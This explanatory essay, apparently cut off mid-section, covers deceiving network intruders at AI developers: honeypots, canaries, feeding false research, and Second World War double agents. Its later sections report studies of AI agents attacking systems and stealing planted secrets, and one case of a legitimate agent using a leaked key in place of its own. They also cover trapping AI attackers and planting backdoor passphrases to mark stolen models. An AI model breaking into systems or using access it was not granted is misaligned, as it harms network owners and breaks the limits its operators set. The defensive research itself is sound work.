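# Deceiving a discovered intruder with decoys and doctored technology

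## What a defender can do after finding an intruder

Deceiving a discovered intruder is an old practice in espionage and a newer one in computer security. An organisation that finds a spy or a hacker inside it keeps the discovery quiet and chooses what the intruder sees, which may be decoy systems, planted files, or technical material that its own staff have altered so that it fails in use. In the best-known case, the Farewell operation of the early 1980s, the CIA by its own account passed flawed technology to Soviet collectors. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have a particular interest in such deception because foreign states and rival firms have good reason to steal their models and methods. The obvious alternative is to throw the intruder out, so anyone arguing for deception has to show that it works better than removal.

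Suppose an AI developer's security staff discover that a foreign intelligence service has been reading the company's network for five months. The service is an intruder, which here means any person, group or AI agent with unauthorised access to an organisation's systems or secrets. It also has persistent access, meaning access that lasts for weeks or years and survives restarts, password changes and partial clean-ups. It may have got in by ordinary means. Stan (2026) reported in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* that a China-aligned group had posed as a former White House official and as an employee of the AI company Anthropic to steal the logins of AI policy experts. The same trick could get the service an engineer's password to the company's network.

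### What there is to take

The most valuable item on the network is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A thief who copies them can run the model if they also have its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, which they might infer from the weights themselves. RAND (2024), a policy research organisation, singled out weights because they embody everything that is hard about training: the computing power, the data and the algorithmic improvements. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), on the estimate RAND used. Both models are now old, but a thief still avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. Nobody monitors what the thief does with it, and none of the developer's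 restrictions on its use apply.

Training code and research notes are worth stealing because a rival who reads them can get the gains from better algorithms without running the experiments. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. These insights are compact and spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, so they can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A model's outputs are also valuable to a rival, who can train another model on them, a practice called distillation. In September 2026, US agencies accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model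 Distillation Attacks* (2026).

### Four responses, in order of ambition

The least ambitious response is eviction, which means removing every route the intruder can use to get in or stay in. This stops the losses, but it also ends any chance of learning what the service was looking for and alerts the service that the developer has found it. A state agency that loses its access will probably try again by a route the developer has not thought of, and the defenders will then start from nothing.

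A defender can instead leave the intruder alone for a while and watch. Security staff record which tools the intruder uses, which files it opens first and which machines it visits, and they may find other footholds this way. The defender loses real files in the meantime, because the intruder is still working in the real network.

A defender can try to keep learning about an intruder without letting it steal anything real by steering it into a honeypot, a decoy system built to be attacked. The US cybersecurity agency CISA suggests in its *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) that federal agencies with advanced defensive staff might redirect an adversary to a sandbox (an isolated environment) or to a whole network of honeypots. They might also plant fictitious data and fake accounts as canaries, items that no honest user needs, so their use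 signals an intruder. This is harder in the case of the AI developer because the intruding service has been reading the real network for five months, since the spring. A newcomer may mistake a decoy for the real thing, but this service knows what the directories look like and who writes to whom, and may notice the switch.

Feeding goes further than evicting, watching or confining the intruder. The defender turns the intruder's access into a controlled channel, a route by which the rival collects secrets but whose contents the defender now chooses. The defender can use it to send doctored research results or a flawed design, mixed with feed material, which is true information that the defender can tolerate losing and that keeps up the rival's trust. If this works, the rival spends money and months on things that fail. The other three responses, when they succeed, produce their benefits inside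 the defender's own network. Feeding helps the defender only through what the rival later does with the material, in laboratories the defender cannot inspect. It is also the only response that requires the defender to deliberately hand over true secrets.

A defender can combine these options. Watching usually ends in eviction, and a decoy can be used to feed the intruder doctored material. But all three alternatives to eviction let the intruder stay longer than necessary.

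### What official guidance advises about delay

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave strict advice in 2012 on the risks of letting an intruder continue, but has since changed it. The second revision of its *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* told organisations to choose a containment strategy by considering factors such as the potential damage and theft, the need to preserve evidence, and how long the solution would have to last. It allowed them to redirect an attacker to a sandbox, usually to gather more evidence, once the legal department had considered the plan, but said that other ways of monitoring an attacker "should not be used". NIST reasoned that an organisation that knowingly lets a compromise continue may be liable if the attacker uses the compromised system against somebody else. The guide also called delayed containment dangerous, because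 the attacker could gain higher privileges or break into further systems in the meantime.

The third revision, NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), is now current. It asks organisations to balance the need to recover quickly against the need to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly, and it acknowledges that every such choice involves trade-offs. The passage on sandboxes keeps the instruction to talk to the lawyers first and the warning that intentional delay "can be dangerous". The flat prohibition on other kinds of monitoring has gone from it. NIST also now recommends that investigators check any deception technology they have deployed for further information on the attacker's behaviour, which treats decoys as ordinary equipment. So a developer that delays containment is no longer defying the standard guidance, though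 it gets little encouragement from it either. (Legal duties to report a breach are a separate matter, and may set a limit of their own.)

Another reason to delay eviction is that hurried attempts often fail. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory by US and allied agencies on the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes intruders who maintain several methods of access at once. The agencies advise defenders, where possible, to work out the full extent of the access and then close all of it simultaneously. A partial response may alert the intruders, which would make a full eviction less likely, and may prompt them to hide their access to other organisations' networks. These intruders break into mail servers and administrators' accounts partly to see whether anyone has detected them.

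CISA advises defenders to warn the users of affected machines by telephone, since the intruder may be reading email, and to coordinate through channels outside the compromised network. It also advises against submitting samples of the intruder's malware to public analysis services, where the intruder might notice them. Even with these precautions, a clean-up may look complete when it isn't. NIST adds that if the intruder is highly sophisticated and the full scope of its methods remains unclear, defenders may need to replace the hardware of every compromised system.

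"Evict at once" therefore has to mean "evict as soon as you know what to evict". Any competent eviction includes some silent watching, and the main decision is how long to continue once the defenders believe they know the full extent of the intrusion.

### When another week of watching pays

One can put that decision as a simple rule. Let V be the value of what the defender will learn in another week, L the loss that the intruder causes in an ordinary week, p the chance of a serious loss during that week, and D the size of the serious loss. Watching for another week pays only if

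V > L + p × D.

In an invented example, another week of watching the intruder is worth 3 units to the developer, the ordinary weekly loss is 1, and there is a 5% chance of losing an extra 20. The expected loss is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2, which is less than 3, so the developer should keep watching. If the possible extra loss is 50, the expected loss rises to 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5, and the developer should remove the intruder. The break-even point is a possible extra loss of 40.

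The developer has to repeat the calculation every week, and the result tends to get worse. V falls because the developer learns most of what it can from an intruder's habits early on. Meanwhile, the risk accumulates. A 5% weekly chance of disaster amounts to about 40% over ten weeks. But if an eviction today would probably miss a foothold, V should include the better chance of a complete eviction next week, which may be the largest part of V at the beginning.

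Jeff Wagner ran information security operations at the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) when hackers broke into it. He told congressional investigators that after two months of secret monitoring, "the risk of kicking them out too early had come and gone", and the danger had become leaving them in too long, according to CBS News' *Report slams government agency for missed opportunities before hack*. He was making the same calculation as the rule above, but without the algebra. Nobody can measure p or D precisely, so the rule is useful mainly for showing which guess the decision depends on.

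For weights, the decision depends almost entirely on p, the weekly chance that the intruder succeeds in copying them. An intruder who reads research notes does damage roughly in proportion to time, which L represents sensibly. With weights, the defender loses nothing until the intruder copies them, but a single successful copy takes everything. If D is 1,000 in the example, with V still at 3 and L at 1, watching is worthwhile only if p stays below 0.2%. A security team that has just learned that it overlooked an intruder for five months cannot promise to keep the chance that low.

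Reviewing the decision once a week is also too slow. RAND puts the weights of frontier models in the terabytes. At one gigabit per second, an intruder can copy out a terabyte in a little over two hours, so the weights may already be stolen by the time the team holds its weekly review.

The size of the weights helps the defender, as RAND points out, because it makes copying easier to monitor or prevent, and most people who use a model never need to read the weights directly. A developer can keep them behind interfaces that answer queries and resist copying. A patient thief can copy slowly to attract less attention (at ten megabits per second the same terabyte takes about nine days), but good engineering can still make p very small. A stolen model also loses value as better ones appear. The sensible policy is to watch an intruder only in parts of the network from which nobody can reach the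 weights. The developer has to isolate those parts before it discovers the intruder, because doing so afterwards is the kind of partial response that may alert the intruder.

### The foothold nobody has found

Unlike the defenders discussed so far, OPM was only partly right about where its intruder was. The agency kept the files of background investigations for US security clearances, with details of applicants' finances, drug use and mental health. On 20 March 2014, the government's computer emergency team told OPM that data was leaving its network. According to Krebs on Security (2016), OPM and its partners decided to monitor the hacker to gather counterintelligence.

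The monitoring had drawbacks from the start. While OPM watched, the hacker took documents describing the systems that held the background investigations, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016). A witness told the committee that these would have made an attacker more familiar with how the systems fitted together, and might have contained account and machine names. The hacker then installed keystroke-recording software on the workstations of several database administrators. Because this brought the hacker too close, OPM removed the hacker it had been monitoring on 27 May, in an operation its staff called the "Big Bang". It reset administrative accounts, built new accounts for compromised users and took compromised systems offline.

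OPM did not know that a second hacker had entered its network on 7 May, while it was monitoring the first. The second hacker logged in with the credentials of a contractor that carried out background investigations, then installed malware and created a back door. That hacker took the background investigation files in July and August, the personnel records of 4.2 million people in December, and fingerprint data the following March. OPM found the first sign of this intrusion on 15 April 2015, almost eleven months after the Big Bang. The files covered more than 21.5 million people.

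It isn't clear that OPM should have evicted the intruder in March. Doing so would have saved at least some of the documents, but would not by itself have stopped someone from logging in with a contractor's valid password in May. The committee's investigators put more blame on missing basic security measures, and concluded that two-factor authentication for remote logins would have prevented the intruder's continued access. OPM's director disagreed with much of their report, according to CBS News, and the committee's senior Democrat declined to support it, partly because he thought it failed to deal properly with the role of contractors. But nobody seems to dispute that competent people, with help from the FBI and the National Security Agency, watched one intruder closely for two months and believed they had the situation under control.

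Suppose OPM had planted false personnel files for the hacker it was watching. The other hacker, whom it had not detected, would have kept stealing the real ones. *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a House Oversight Committee staff report, concludes that the two breaches were likely connected and possibly coordinated. If so, someone could have compared the false files with the real ones, and each discrepancy would have shown what the Americans were trying to hide. An undetected foothold therefore gives the rival a way to detect the deception, and perhaps to exploit it, while secrets continue to leak.

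A developer can search for such a foothold but cannot prove that there is none. NIST tells investigators to look for signs of compromise on other potential targets as well as on the machines they know about, and warns that a superficial search may allow an incident to continue indefinitely elsewhere. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance of a second foothold and that a search would find it 70% of the time if it existed. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a second foothold falls to about 11%. That is a real improvement, but still a poor basis for an operation that must run for a year. Repeating the search with the same tools adds little, because they will miss the same things again. An engineer said that a detection tool from an outside firm, Cylance, "lit up like a Christmas tree" when OPM eventually brought it in.

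The second foothold also need not be on the network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways in which a rival could get hold of algorithmic insights. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence, and other routes through staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of adversary. An employee who talks too freely at a conference can contradict a doctored research note without knowing that it exists. Control of the channel is therefore always a matter of degree. It is likely to be highest for material that few people know about and that exists in one place, which favours deception about weights over deception about ideas.

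### The conditions for feeding an intruder

Feeding keeps the intruder in place for longer than watching does, and adds the cost of whatever true material the defender gives away. To do better than eviction it has to harm the rival, or at least slow it down, by more than all this costs. That can happen only if five conditions hold, and they serve as the premises of any argument for feeding:

1. The defender controls the channel. If the rival has another route to the same secrets, it can go on stealing the real ones and use them to check the false ones.
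2. The rival believes the material. Its analysts will test what they can, and a rival that sees through the deception learns what the defender wanted it to think.
3. The rival acts on it. A file that an intelligence service admires and puts in an archive harms nobody.
4. Acting on it costs the rival more than the true content helps. Convincing material is mostly true, and a competent engineer may repair the flaw and keep the rest.
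5. The harm stays with the rival. It must not fall on the rival's customers, on bystanders, or on the defender's own staff, who may come across the doctored version and trust it.

The operation needs all five of these conditions, and even when they all hold, the gain may be too small to justify the weeks of exposure. Each condition can seem plausible on its own, which makes it easy to forget that all of them are needed. If each has an 80% chance of holding, given that those before it hold, then all five hold about one time in three. In the other cases, the developer has kept a hostile service in its network and given it true information, and has either gained nothing or ended up worse off.

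## Canary data, honeypots and marked models

Feeding an intruder false research can fail at any of five points, but deception has simpler uses, with much less that can go wrong. A well-documented early example began in August 1986 at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory (LBL), a Californian research institute that did no classified work. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at the lab, noticed a 75-cent error in the accounts for a shared machine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring*. Somebody had added a user account without a billing address. The staff deleted it but soon found that an intruder was still in the system with a manager's privileges.

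### The invented missile-defence files

The laboratory decided to leave the intruder's access open and trace him. As Stoll recounted in *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (1988), the staff connected printers to the incoming lines and recorded every keystroke. They avoided monitoring software, which an intruder with a manager's privileges could have discovered. When a stolen account name appeared on a line, a modem dialled the operator's pager. If the intruder began deleting files, the operator could cut him off. If he seemed to be downloading something sensitive, the operator could add noise to the line to mimic a network fault. The intruder searched the laboratory's email for signs that anyone had noticed him, so the staff discussed him by telephone and left several false messages for him to find.

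LBL's staff watched the intruder for ten months. In that time he tried to enter about 450 computers, most of them at military and defence contractors' sites, and got into more than 30. The staff generally warned the managers of the computers he attacked. But he used LBL mainly as a stepping stone, so other organisations bore much of the risk of leaving him alone, and Stoll asked whether LBL had become a party to the attacks. He answered that closing the hole would hardly have reduced the intruder's access to the military network, and that nobody could have been sure of removing him from LBL. The intruder once hid programs in a system and came back to use them almost a year later, after its managers had patched the original flaw.

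Technicians traced the intruder's connections to a city in West Germany, but he seldom stayed on the line for more than a few minutes, which was too short to find the individual telephone. The printouts showed that he searched files for words such as "nuclear" and "sdi", for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile-defence programme of the time. So Stoll and his colleagues wrote several fake memos about how computers would support SDI research. They made the files readable only by the owner and a system manager, and set alarms on them. They also added a mailing list and form letters in which a non-existent secretary offered further documents by post. The intruder found the files and spent more than an hour reading them, which gave the technicians time to finish the trace.

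A few months later someone in the United States wrote to the secretary, asking for classified information and a place on the mailing list. Stoll concluded that the files' contents had travelled from Germany to a contact in America, and left that part of the case to the FBI. In March 1989 a West German official announced the arrest of three hackers who had allegedly sold military passwords and codes to the Soviets, the Los Angeles Times reported.

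### Detecting, studying and delaying

The SDI files set off an alarm when opened, because only the intruder had a reason to open them. They also kept him connected and showed what he wanted and, through the letter, that he had associates. Defenders today often build a different kind of decoy for each of these purposes.

A canary detects an intruder as soon as somebody touches it, so it has to look plausible only for a moment. Security researchers also call canaries honeytokens. According to *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating them, Spitzner sorted them into fake user accounts, artificial files, dummy database records and synthetic credentials. Juels and Rivest later introduced honeywords, decoy passwords stored among the real ones. A thief who steals a list with one real password among twenty lookalikes and picks at random has a 95% chance of setting off the alarm.

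A honeypot is mainly for studying intruders, so it has to keep them working in the decoy system long enough to reveal their tools and aims, which takes a lot of effort. Kimberly Ferguson-Walter, who has led the US government's experiments on decoys, warns in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (2022) that keeping a honeypot safe, realistic and current takes more effort than many network operators can spare.

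A decoy document is meant to take up the intruder's time, as the SDI memos did. Its text matters because it has to keep the intruder reading, and somebody has to write it or mass-produce it with software. The three kinds overlap in practice, since a decoy document with an alarm is also a canary, and a honeypot wastes the intruder's time as well as yielding information.

### How a canary raises an alarm

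A defender can plant a fake password for a storage account in a single place an intruder will search, such as a configuration file on an engineer's laptop. The defender sets the storage service to refuse the password but report any attempt to use it. When an intruder tries it, the security team receives the time of the attempt and the address it came from. Because the password was in only one place, the team also knows which machine the intruder has been reading.

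A model file can work in the same way. In NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries*, the company's engineers start from Pickle, a file format of the Python programming language. A Pickle file can hold instructions as well as numbers, and the computer runs those instructions when someone loads the file. This is normally a hazard, since a stranger's model can carry malware, but the engineers turned it to the defender's advantage:

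1. The defender gets a unique internet hostname from Thinkst, a company that provides canaries.
2. The defender inserts code into the model file that looks up this hostname, and leaves the rest of the model working normally.
3. The file goes into a private store, in a place where authorised staff are unlikely to use it.
4. An intruder copies the file and loads it, and the intruder's machine silently looks up the hostname.
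5. Thinkst's server receives the request and alerts the defender.

The alert comes after the theft, and only if the thief's machine runs the code and can reach the internet. An intelligence service that opens stolen files on an isolated computer would not trigger it. NVIDIA prefers safer formats such as safetensors, and a thief who expects a well-run developer to use one may be suspicious of a Pickle file.

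Canaries are useful because their alarms are seldom false. Suppose an ordinary detector examines 10,000 innocent events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, which makes ten false alarms a day, or 300 a month. If an intruder triggers one real alarm a month, only one alarm in 301 is real. By contrast, nobody has an honest reason to open a canary. Even if a curious employee opens it once a year and the intruder opens it once a month, twelve alarms out of thirteen are real.

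A silent canary is weaker evidence than a triggered one, because the intruder may have looked elsewhere. If an intruder has a 10% chance of touching any one canary, twenty independent canaries will catch the intruder with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Canaries help with undiscovered footholds because they can expose an intruder whom the detection software misses. In the earlier example, a clean search lowers the chance of a second foothold from 30% to 11%. If the twenty canaries then stay silent, it falls to about 1.5%.

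That result overstates how well canaries work, because it treats them as independent. An intruder who recognises one may recognise them all, and an intruder who has stolen descriptions of the network, as the first hacker did at OPM, can go straight to the real files. Canaries planted after the intruder arrived may also stand out as new, so it is better to plant them before anyone breaks in.

The assumption that honest users leave canaries alone is also weaker when some users are AI agents. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a legitimate agent the correct key to a records service. The agent came across a planted key that looked like a leak, used it instead of its own, and lost its access. This happened once, with a small model. But an AI developer whose own agents search its files all day should expect some false alarms like this, and should make its response to a triggered canary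 easy to reverse.

### Experiments on professional hackers

Ferguson-Walter began with a case study of a red team, professionals hired to attack an organisation's network and find its weaknesses. Its three members went through four exercises, about six months apart, on a working research network. Cheap decoys made up 19% of the machines on the part of the network they attacked. When the team did not know about the decoys, they aimed 83% of their exploits at them, so the average decoy attracted about twenty times as many exploits as the average real machine. They blamed the failures on their own typing or on unreliable tools. In a later exercise, the researchers falsely told the team that there were decoys. The team spent a lot of time hunting for them and confidently identified some real machines as fake.

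The Tularosa study, which ran mostly in 2017, repeated the test on a larger scale. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, by Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, reports that 138 professional penetration testers took part. The researchers divided them into four groups, depending on whether the network contained decoys and whether the testers had heard that it might. Networks with decoys had 50 real machines and 50 fake ones.

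Ferguson-Walter reports that every tester who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before breaking into a real machine, which is strong evidence that decoys help detect intruders. Successful uses of the most popular exploit also fell by 65% when decoys were present. The evidence that decoys attract attackers is weaker than in the case study. The testers aimed 52% of their commands at decoys, roughly the decoys' share of the machines, so the decoys spread the attack over more machines but didn't draw it towards themselves.

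The warning made the decoys more effective, contrary to a common belief that deception works only if defenders keep it strictly hidden. Where decoys were present, testers who had heard that there might be deception attacked twice as many decoys, on average, as those who had not, and misidentified 45% more machines. The warning was vague, which seems to make attackers doubt everything. Detailed knowledge seems to help them work around the decoys. In the last exercise of the case study, the three attackers received the user guide to the decoy system and avoided setting off the alarms, although they had to fall back on slower and older techniques.

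Another experiment, the Moonraker study, tested several deceptions on individual machines. Significantly fewer participants completed their task, and those who did took longer.

These exercises lasted a day or two, and no defenders were on the network to respond to noisy attacks, so the testers had good reason to hurry. Over half said their usual jobs lasted a week or more. A foreign intelligence service that has spent five months in a developer's network can be much more careful, so the experiments are weak evidence of how it would fare.

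There is less evidence from organisations that use decoys in practice. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) ran trials with 121 organisations and 14 commercial providers. Most organisations thought deception could be valuable, particularly for detecting novel threats, but they had few outcome measurements to show it, according to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and 'cyber deception' tactics*. The NCSC also warned that badly configured tools can miss threats, create a false sense of security and even give attackers a way in. Only about 10% of organisations were willing to announce that they used deception, although there are signs that doing so makes attackers less confident. The NCSC plans to gather more evidence by deploying two million honeytokens and more than 200,000 decoy systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*.

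### Experiments on AI attackers

AI agents can now carry out many of the same attacks as human intruders, but decoys affect them differently. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, summarises a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton, who showed 21 AI models 174 made-up snapshots of computer systems, such as file listings and web-server logs, and asked them to mark what they would attack and what looked like a trap. The models fell for the traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human attackers in an earlier study.

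When a model's written reasoning identified a trap, the model still marked it for attack 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged traps in 98% of its reasoning and Llama 4 Maverick in only 10%, yet they fell for traps at similar rates, 73% and 68%. Traps distracted people, who marked 22% fewer real weaknesses when traps were nearby, but the researchers found no significant effect of this kind on the models.

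Horizon3.ai has a commercial interest in these results. It says in *Beyond the Perimeter* that it was a partner in the NCSC's programme and plans to use the lessons to improve its products. The design is also far from a real attack because each model answered in a single turn, with no tools or memory, as the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*. A model could therefore mark both the bait and the real weakness without losing time, whereas a working agent that pursues a decoy has less time for its target.

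Another vendor, Tracebit, tested working agents in *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) and found that deception could greatly distract them. Researchers gave seven models low-level access to accounts in Amazon's cloud and two hours to reach protected data or higher privileges, and recorded 773 runs. With ordinary canaries in place, 70 of 71 runs reached at least one objective. When the researchers added nine more elaborate traps, only 13 of 70 did. One trap, a fake security report that labelled real targets as canaries, on its own cut the successful runs of four models from 39 out of 40 to 2 out of 40.

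The two vendors' results conflict less than they appear to. Tracebit's baseline included canaries, which stopped almost none of the agents, much as Prinos, Brush and Denton would have predicted. Material written to change the agents' plans did mislead them, though some models resisted even that. OpenAI's Astra took 81 minutes on runs that had previously taken 9, but still reached an objective in 8 runs out of 10, and Tracebit has found that more capable models are harder to deceive. Canaries worked better as alarms. In an earlier Tracebit benchmark, they gave a warning before the attack succeeded in 95.9% of the runs that ended in a compromise.

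Researchers without a product to sell have run their own tests with live agents. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (2025), Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky built traps that exploit the weaknesses of language models, including some that catch an agent in a loop. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports that these traps protected all eleven practice machines on which the team tried them.

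The most thorough test is *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), from Soongsil University in South Korea. An AI planner read the source code of web applications and planted fake pages and credentials in them. Once an attacker touched one of these, or sent a recognisable attack to a part of the application that the planner had marked as risky, a router diverted all its later requests to an isolated copy. Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 real applications without the defence and 5 with it. ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies used in 2026, went from 20 to none, though only 31 of its runs against the defence were valid. On 20 new applications it went from 15 to none. ARTEX could still break in, but its successful attacks were against the isolated copy, in 14 of the 40 cases and 12 of the 20 new ones.

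The Soongsil team also found that ARTEX reported a planted secret to its operator as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs. Ten of its reports called some item a decoy, but five of those still presented another planted item as real. In one case, ARTEX concluded from a failed login that an administrator's password was a decoy, but then reported a secret key from the same file. So naming a trap doesn't guarantee avoiding it in live attacks either, at least with this attacker.

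Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs against the defences, although it had marked many traps for attack in Horizon3.ai's questionnaire. The two studies measured different things, and an attacker can touch bait very often while hardly ever believing it. Touching bait is enough to set off an alarm, but a defender who wants to feed a rival false information needs the rival to believe it.

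Roh and colleagues did not compare their defence with blocking the attacker without deception, so they could not tell whether the deception prevented anything. Ghifiardi made that comparison on a much smaller scale, using a small model and a mock service that leaked its own key. The agent stole the records in all 20 runs with the leak open, but in none of the 20 with the leak closed and none of the 20 in which a canary key replaced the leaked one. Closing the leak was enough to prevent the thefts. The canary also let the defender identify the attacker and cut it off in 19 of its 20 runs. In an exploratory test, decoys placed beside the leak had no effect, because the agent found the real key and never looked at them.

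All this evidence comes from attackers who had little or no instruction in spotting decoys. When Cordeiro and colleagues told AI attackers how to interpret the known signs of honeypots, the attackers identified 97% of them, up from 19% without the instructions, even though the signs were equally visible in both cases. A well-resourced intelligence service can read the published research on honeypots and give its agents the same advice, so a developer should not count on the decoys' high success rates lasting.

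### Marks that identify a stolen model

After its weights are stolen, a developer may want to know whether a model that somebody else is offering is a copy. If it has already trained a hidden trigger (also called a backdoor) into its own model, meaning a behaviour that appears only on a particular input, it can test for that behaviour. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests a secret passphrase. The developer could train the model to give an odd reply to a string of words that no customer would type, then enter that string into a suspicious model and see whether it gives the same reply.

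A single match might be a coincidence. If an unrelated model would give the odd reply to a passphrase one time in a thousand, it would match three independent passphrases by chance only one time in a billion. Three matches are therefore much more persuasive to a court or a government. The developer has to use the passphrases sparingly, because whoever runs the suspicious model can record the questions it receives and block those passphrases afterwards.

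A fingerprint identifies a model without a planted secret. The developer records a characteristic pattern, either in the weights or in the model's replies to unusual questions, and looks for the same pattern in the suspect. If the thief has published the weights, the developer can compare them directly. If the thief sells only answers, the developer has to rely on the replies, but similar replies could also come from a rival that distilled the model without stealing the file. Banerjee expects that some thieves would retrain a stolen model to remove its safety restrictions. This might damage a passphrase or a fingerprint, so a developer should test its marks against retraining before relying on them.

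None of these marks helps if the thief uses the model only in private, because the developer then has nothing to query or inspect. The thieves that developers have most reason to fear are likely to do just that. Banerjee argues that a state would struggle to compete on price with the original developer, which has more computing power, and would suffer diplomatically if the world learned of the theft. The state would gain more by stealing an unreleased model and using it to speed up its own AI research. A canary file could in principle send a signal from inside the rival's laboratory, but not from an isolated machine, in which case the developer would depend on a human source or a careless mistake.

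Even when a mark works, it proves only where the model came from. The stolen copy is still as useful to the thief as the original, unless the developer has also deliberately put flaws in the weights.

### Minutes of delay, years of research

Decoys are easier to use than false research because they depend on few of the five conditions. An intruder that touches a canary reveals itself, whether or not it believes the contents and whatever its employers do next. But decoys also do the rival little harm. A false password fails as soon as somebody tries it, and the false secrets in ARTEX's reports would have misled its operators only until they used them.

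The delays are short as well. Stoll's memos held the intruder for about an hour, and Tracebit's traps delayed Astra by 72 minutes. That can be long enough to complete a trace or remove an intruder before it reaches the weights. But a rival's research programme runs for years, and its scientists will carry on with their own experiments while an agent is stuck in a decoy network.

Stoll's memos came closest to doing more. Somebody evidently took them seriously, passed the information on and asked for the rest, so for a time LBL had a channel to people who wanted American military secrets. But the memos contained only invented computer jargon, and no engineer could have built anything from them, even something that didn't work. To mislead a missile programme, their writers would have had to know enough about missile defence to make errors that experts would not notice.

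## How false material is made believable

During the Second World War, Britain's security service, MI5, had to deceive German intelligence officers for more than four years, far longer than the hour for which Stoll's invented memos had to interest one hacker. The officers could check the reports they received against newspapers and aerial photographs. MI5 sent these reports through captured and volunteer German agents who kept reporting to Germany under British control, in what was known as the Double-Cross System. J. C. Masterman, the Oxford historian who chaired the committee supervising it, wrote that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country" in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, a secret report that Britain let him publish in 1972.

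### Turned agents and true reports

MI5 gave many of the agents it caught a choice between working for Britain and facing trial and possible execution. A case officer then managed everything the agent sent. Masterman believed that an agent should live, as far as possible, the life he described to the Germans, so a man who reported on a factory would first go and look at it. This kept small errors out of his messages and prepared him for questions if he ever had to meet his German employers.

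An agent who sent only falsehoods would soon have lost the Germans' trust, so most of what he sent had to be true. The true information least harmful to give away was what Germany already had or could get from a newspaper. Agents could also send important secrets if they arrived too late to be useful. Shortly before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, the agent Garbo (Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard who had volunteered to work for the British) wrote to the Germans that a convoy had sailed with its ships in Mediterranean camouflage. MI5 made sure that the letter was postmarked before the landings but arrived after them. The Germans regretted the delay and praised his work.

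From January 1941 the Twenty Committee (XX in Roman numerals, a double cross) met every week to decide which truths Britain could give away. Its members came from MI5, the foreign intelligence service MI6 and the intelligence branches of the armed forces, so together they could judge whether a fact was safe to release and whether it would contradict another agent's report.

MI5 also needed ways to close a false source without casting doubt on the others. Garbo claimed to have a network of sub-agents, all of them imaginary. One supposedly lived in Liverpool, where he could hardly have missed the ships gathering for North Africa. MI5 had this sub-agent fall ill and die, and put a death notice in a local newspaper. The Germans sent their condolences and agreed to support his widow. A defender who feeds false material to a hacker needs a similar way to stop, such as a routine change of servers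 that cuts off the hacker's access without seeming to be aimed at anyone.

### Confirming what Germany expected

The system's largest operation was its part in Fortitude, the plan to mislead Germany about the invasion of France in 1944. German commanders already thought the main landing would come at the Pas de Calais, the shortest crossing from England, and the British encouraged this belief. People tend to trust a conclusion they have worked out themselves, and the agents seldom stated outright the one they wanted the Germans to reach. They reported fragments, such as a shoulder badge seen in a pub or a column of lorries on a Kent road, and left German analysts to infer from these a large army group in south-east England that did not exist.

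On 9 June, three days after the Normandy landings, Garbo finally drew the conclusion for the Germans, telling them that Normandy was a diversion and the main attack was still to come. Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks. The third condition, that the rival acts on the material, was easily met because the Germans only had to leave their troops where they were. It is much harder to meet with false research, because the rival has to assign engineers and spend money on work it would not otherwise have done.

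Historians disagree about how much of this to credit to the deception. Michael Howard's official history, *Strategic Deception in the Second World War* (1990), stresses the years of patient work spent persuading Germany that the Allies had far more divisions than they did. Mary Kathryn Barbier, in *D-Day Deception* (2007), is more sceptical about how much Fortitude contributed to the success of the landings. Because the Germans already expected an attack at Calais, nobody can say for certain what they would have done without Garbo. The same difficulty applies to any deception that exploits an existing belief. Such a deception is easier to achieve than a change of mind, but its effect is harder to establish.

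### Reading Germany's reaction

MI5 could tell whether the Germans believed its agents because Britain was reading German intelligence messages. The codebreakers at Bletchley Park broke the hand cipher of the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, in December 1940 and its Enigma machine cipher a year later. They could then follow a false report from the Abwehr's Madrid station to Berlin and read the comments officers added on the way. If Berlin doubted an agent, MI5 could repair his story or drop him.

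The Germans' questions to their agents were a second form of feedback, because they revealed what Germany did not know and what it planned to do. (A list of Soviet requirements would later do the same for the CIA.)

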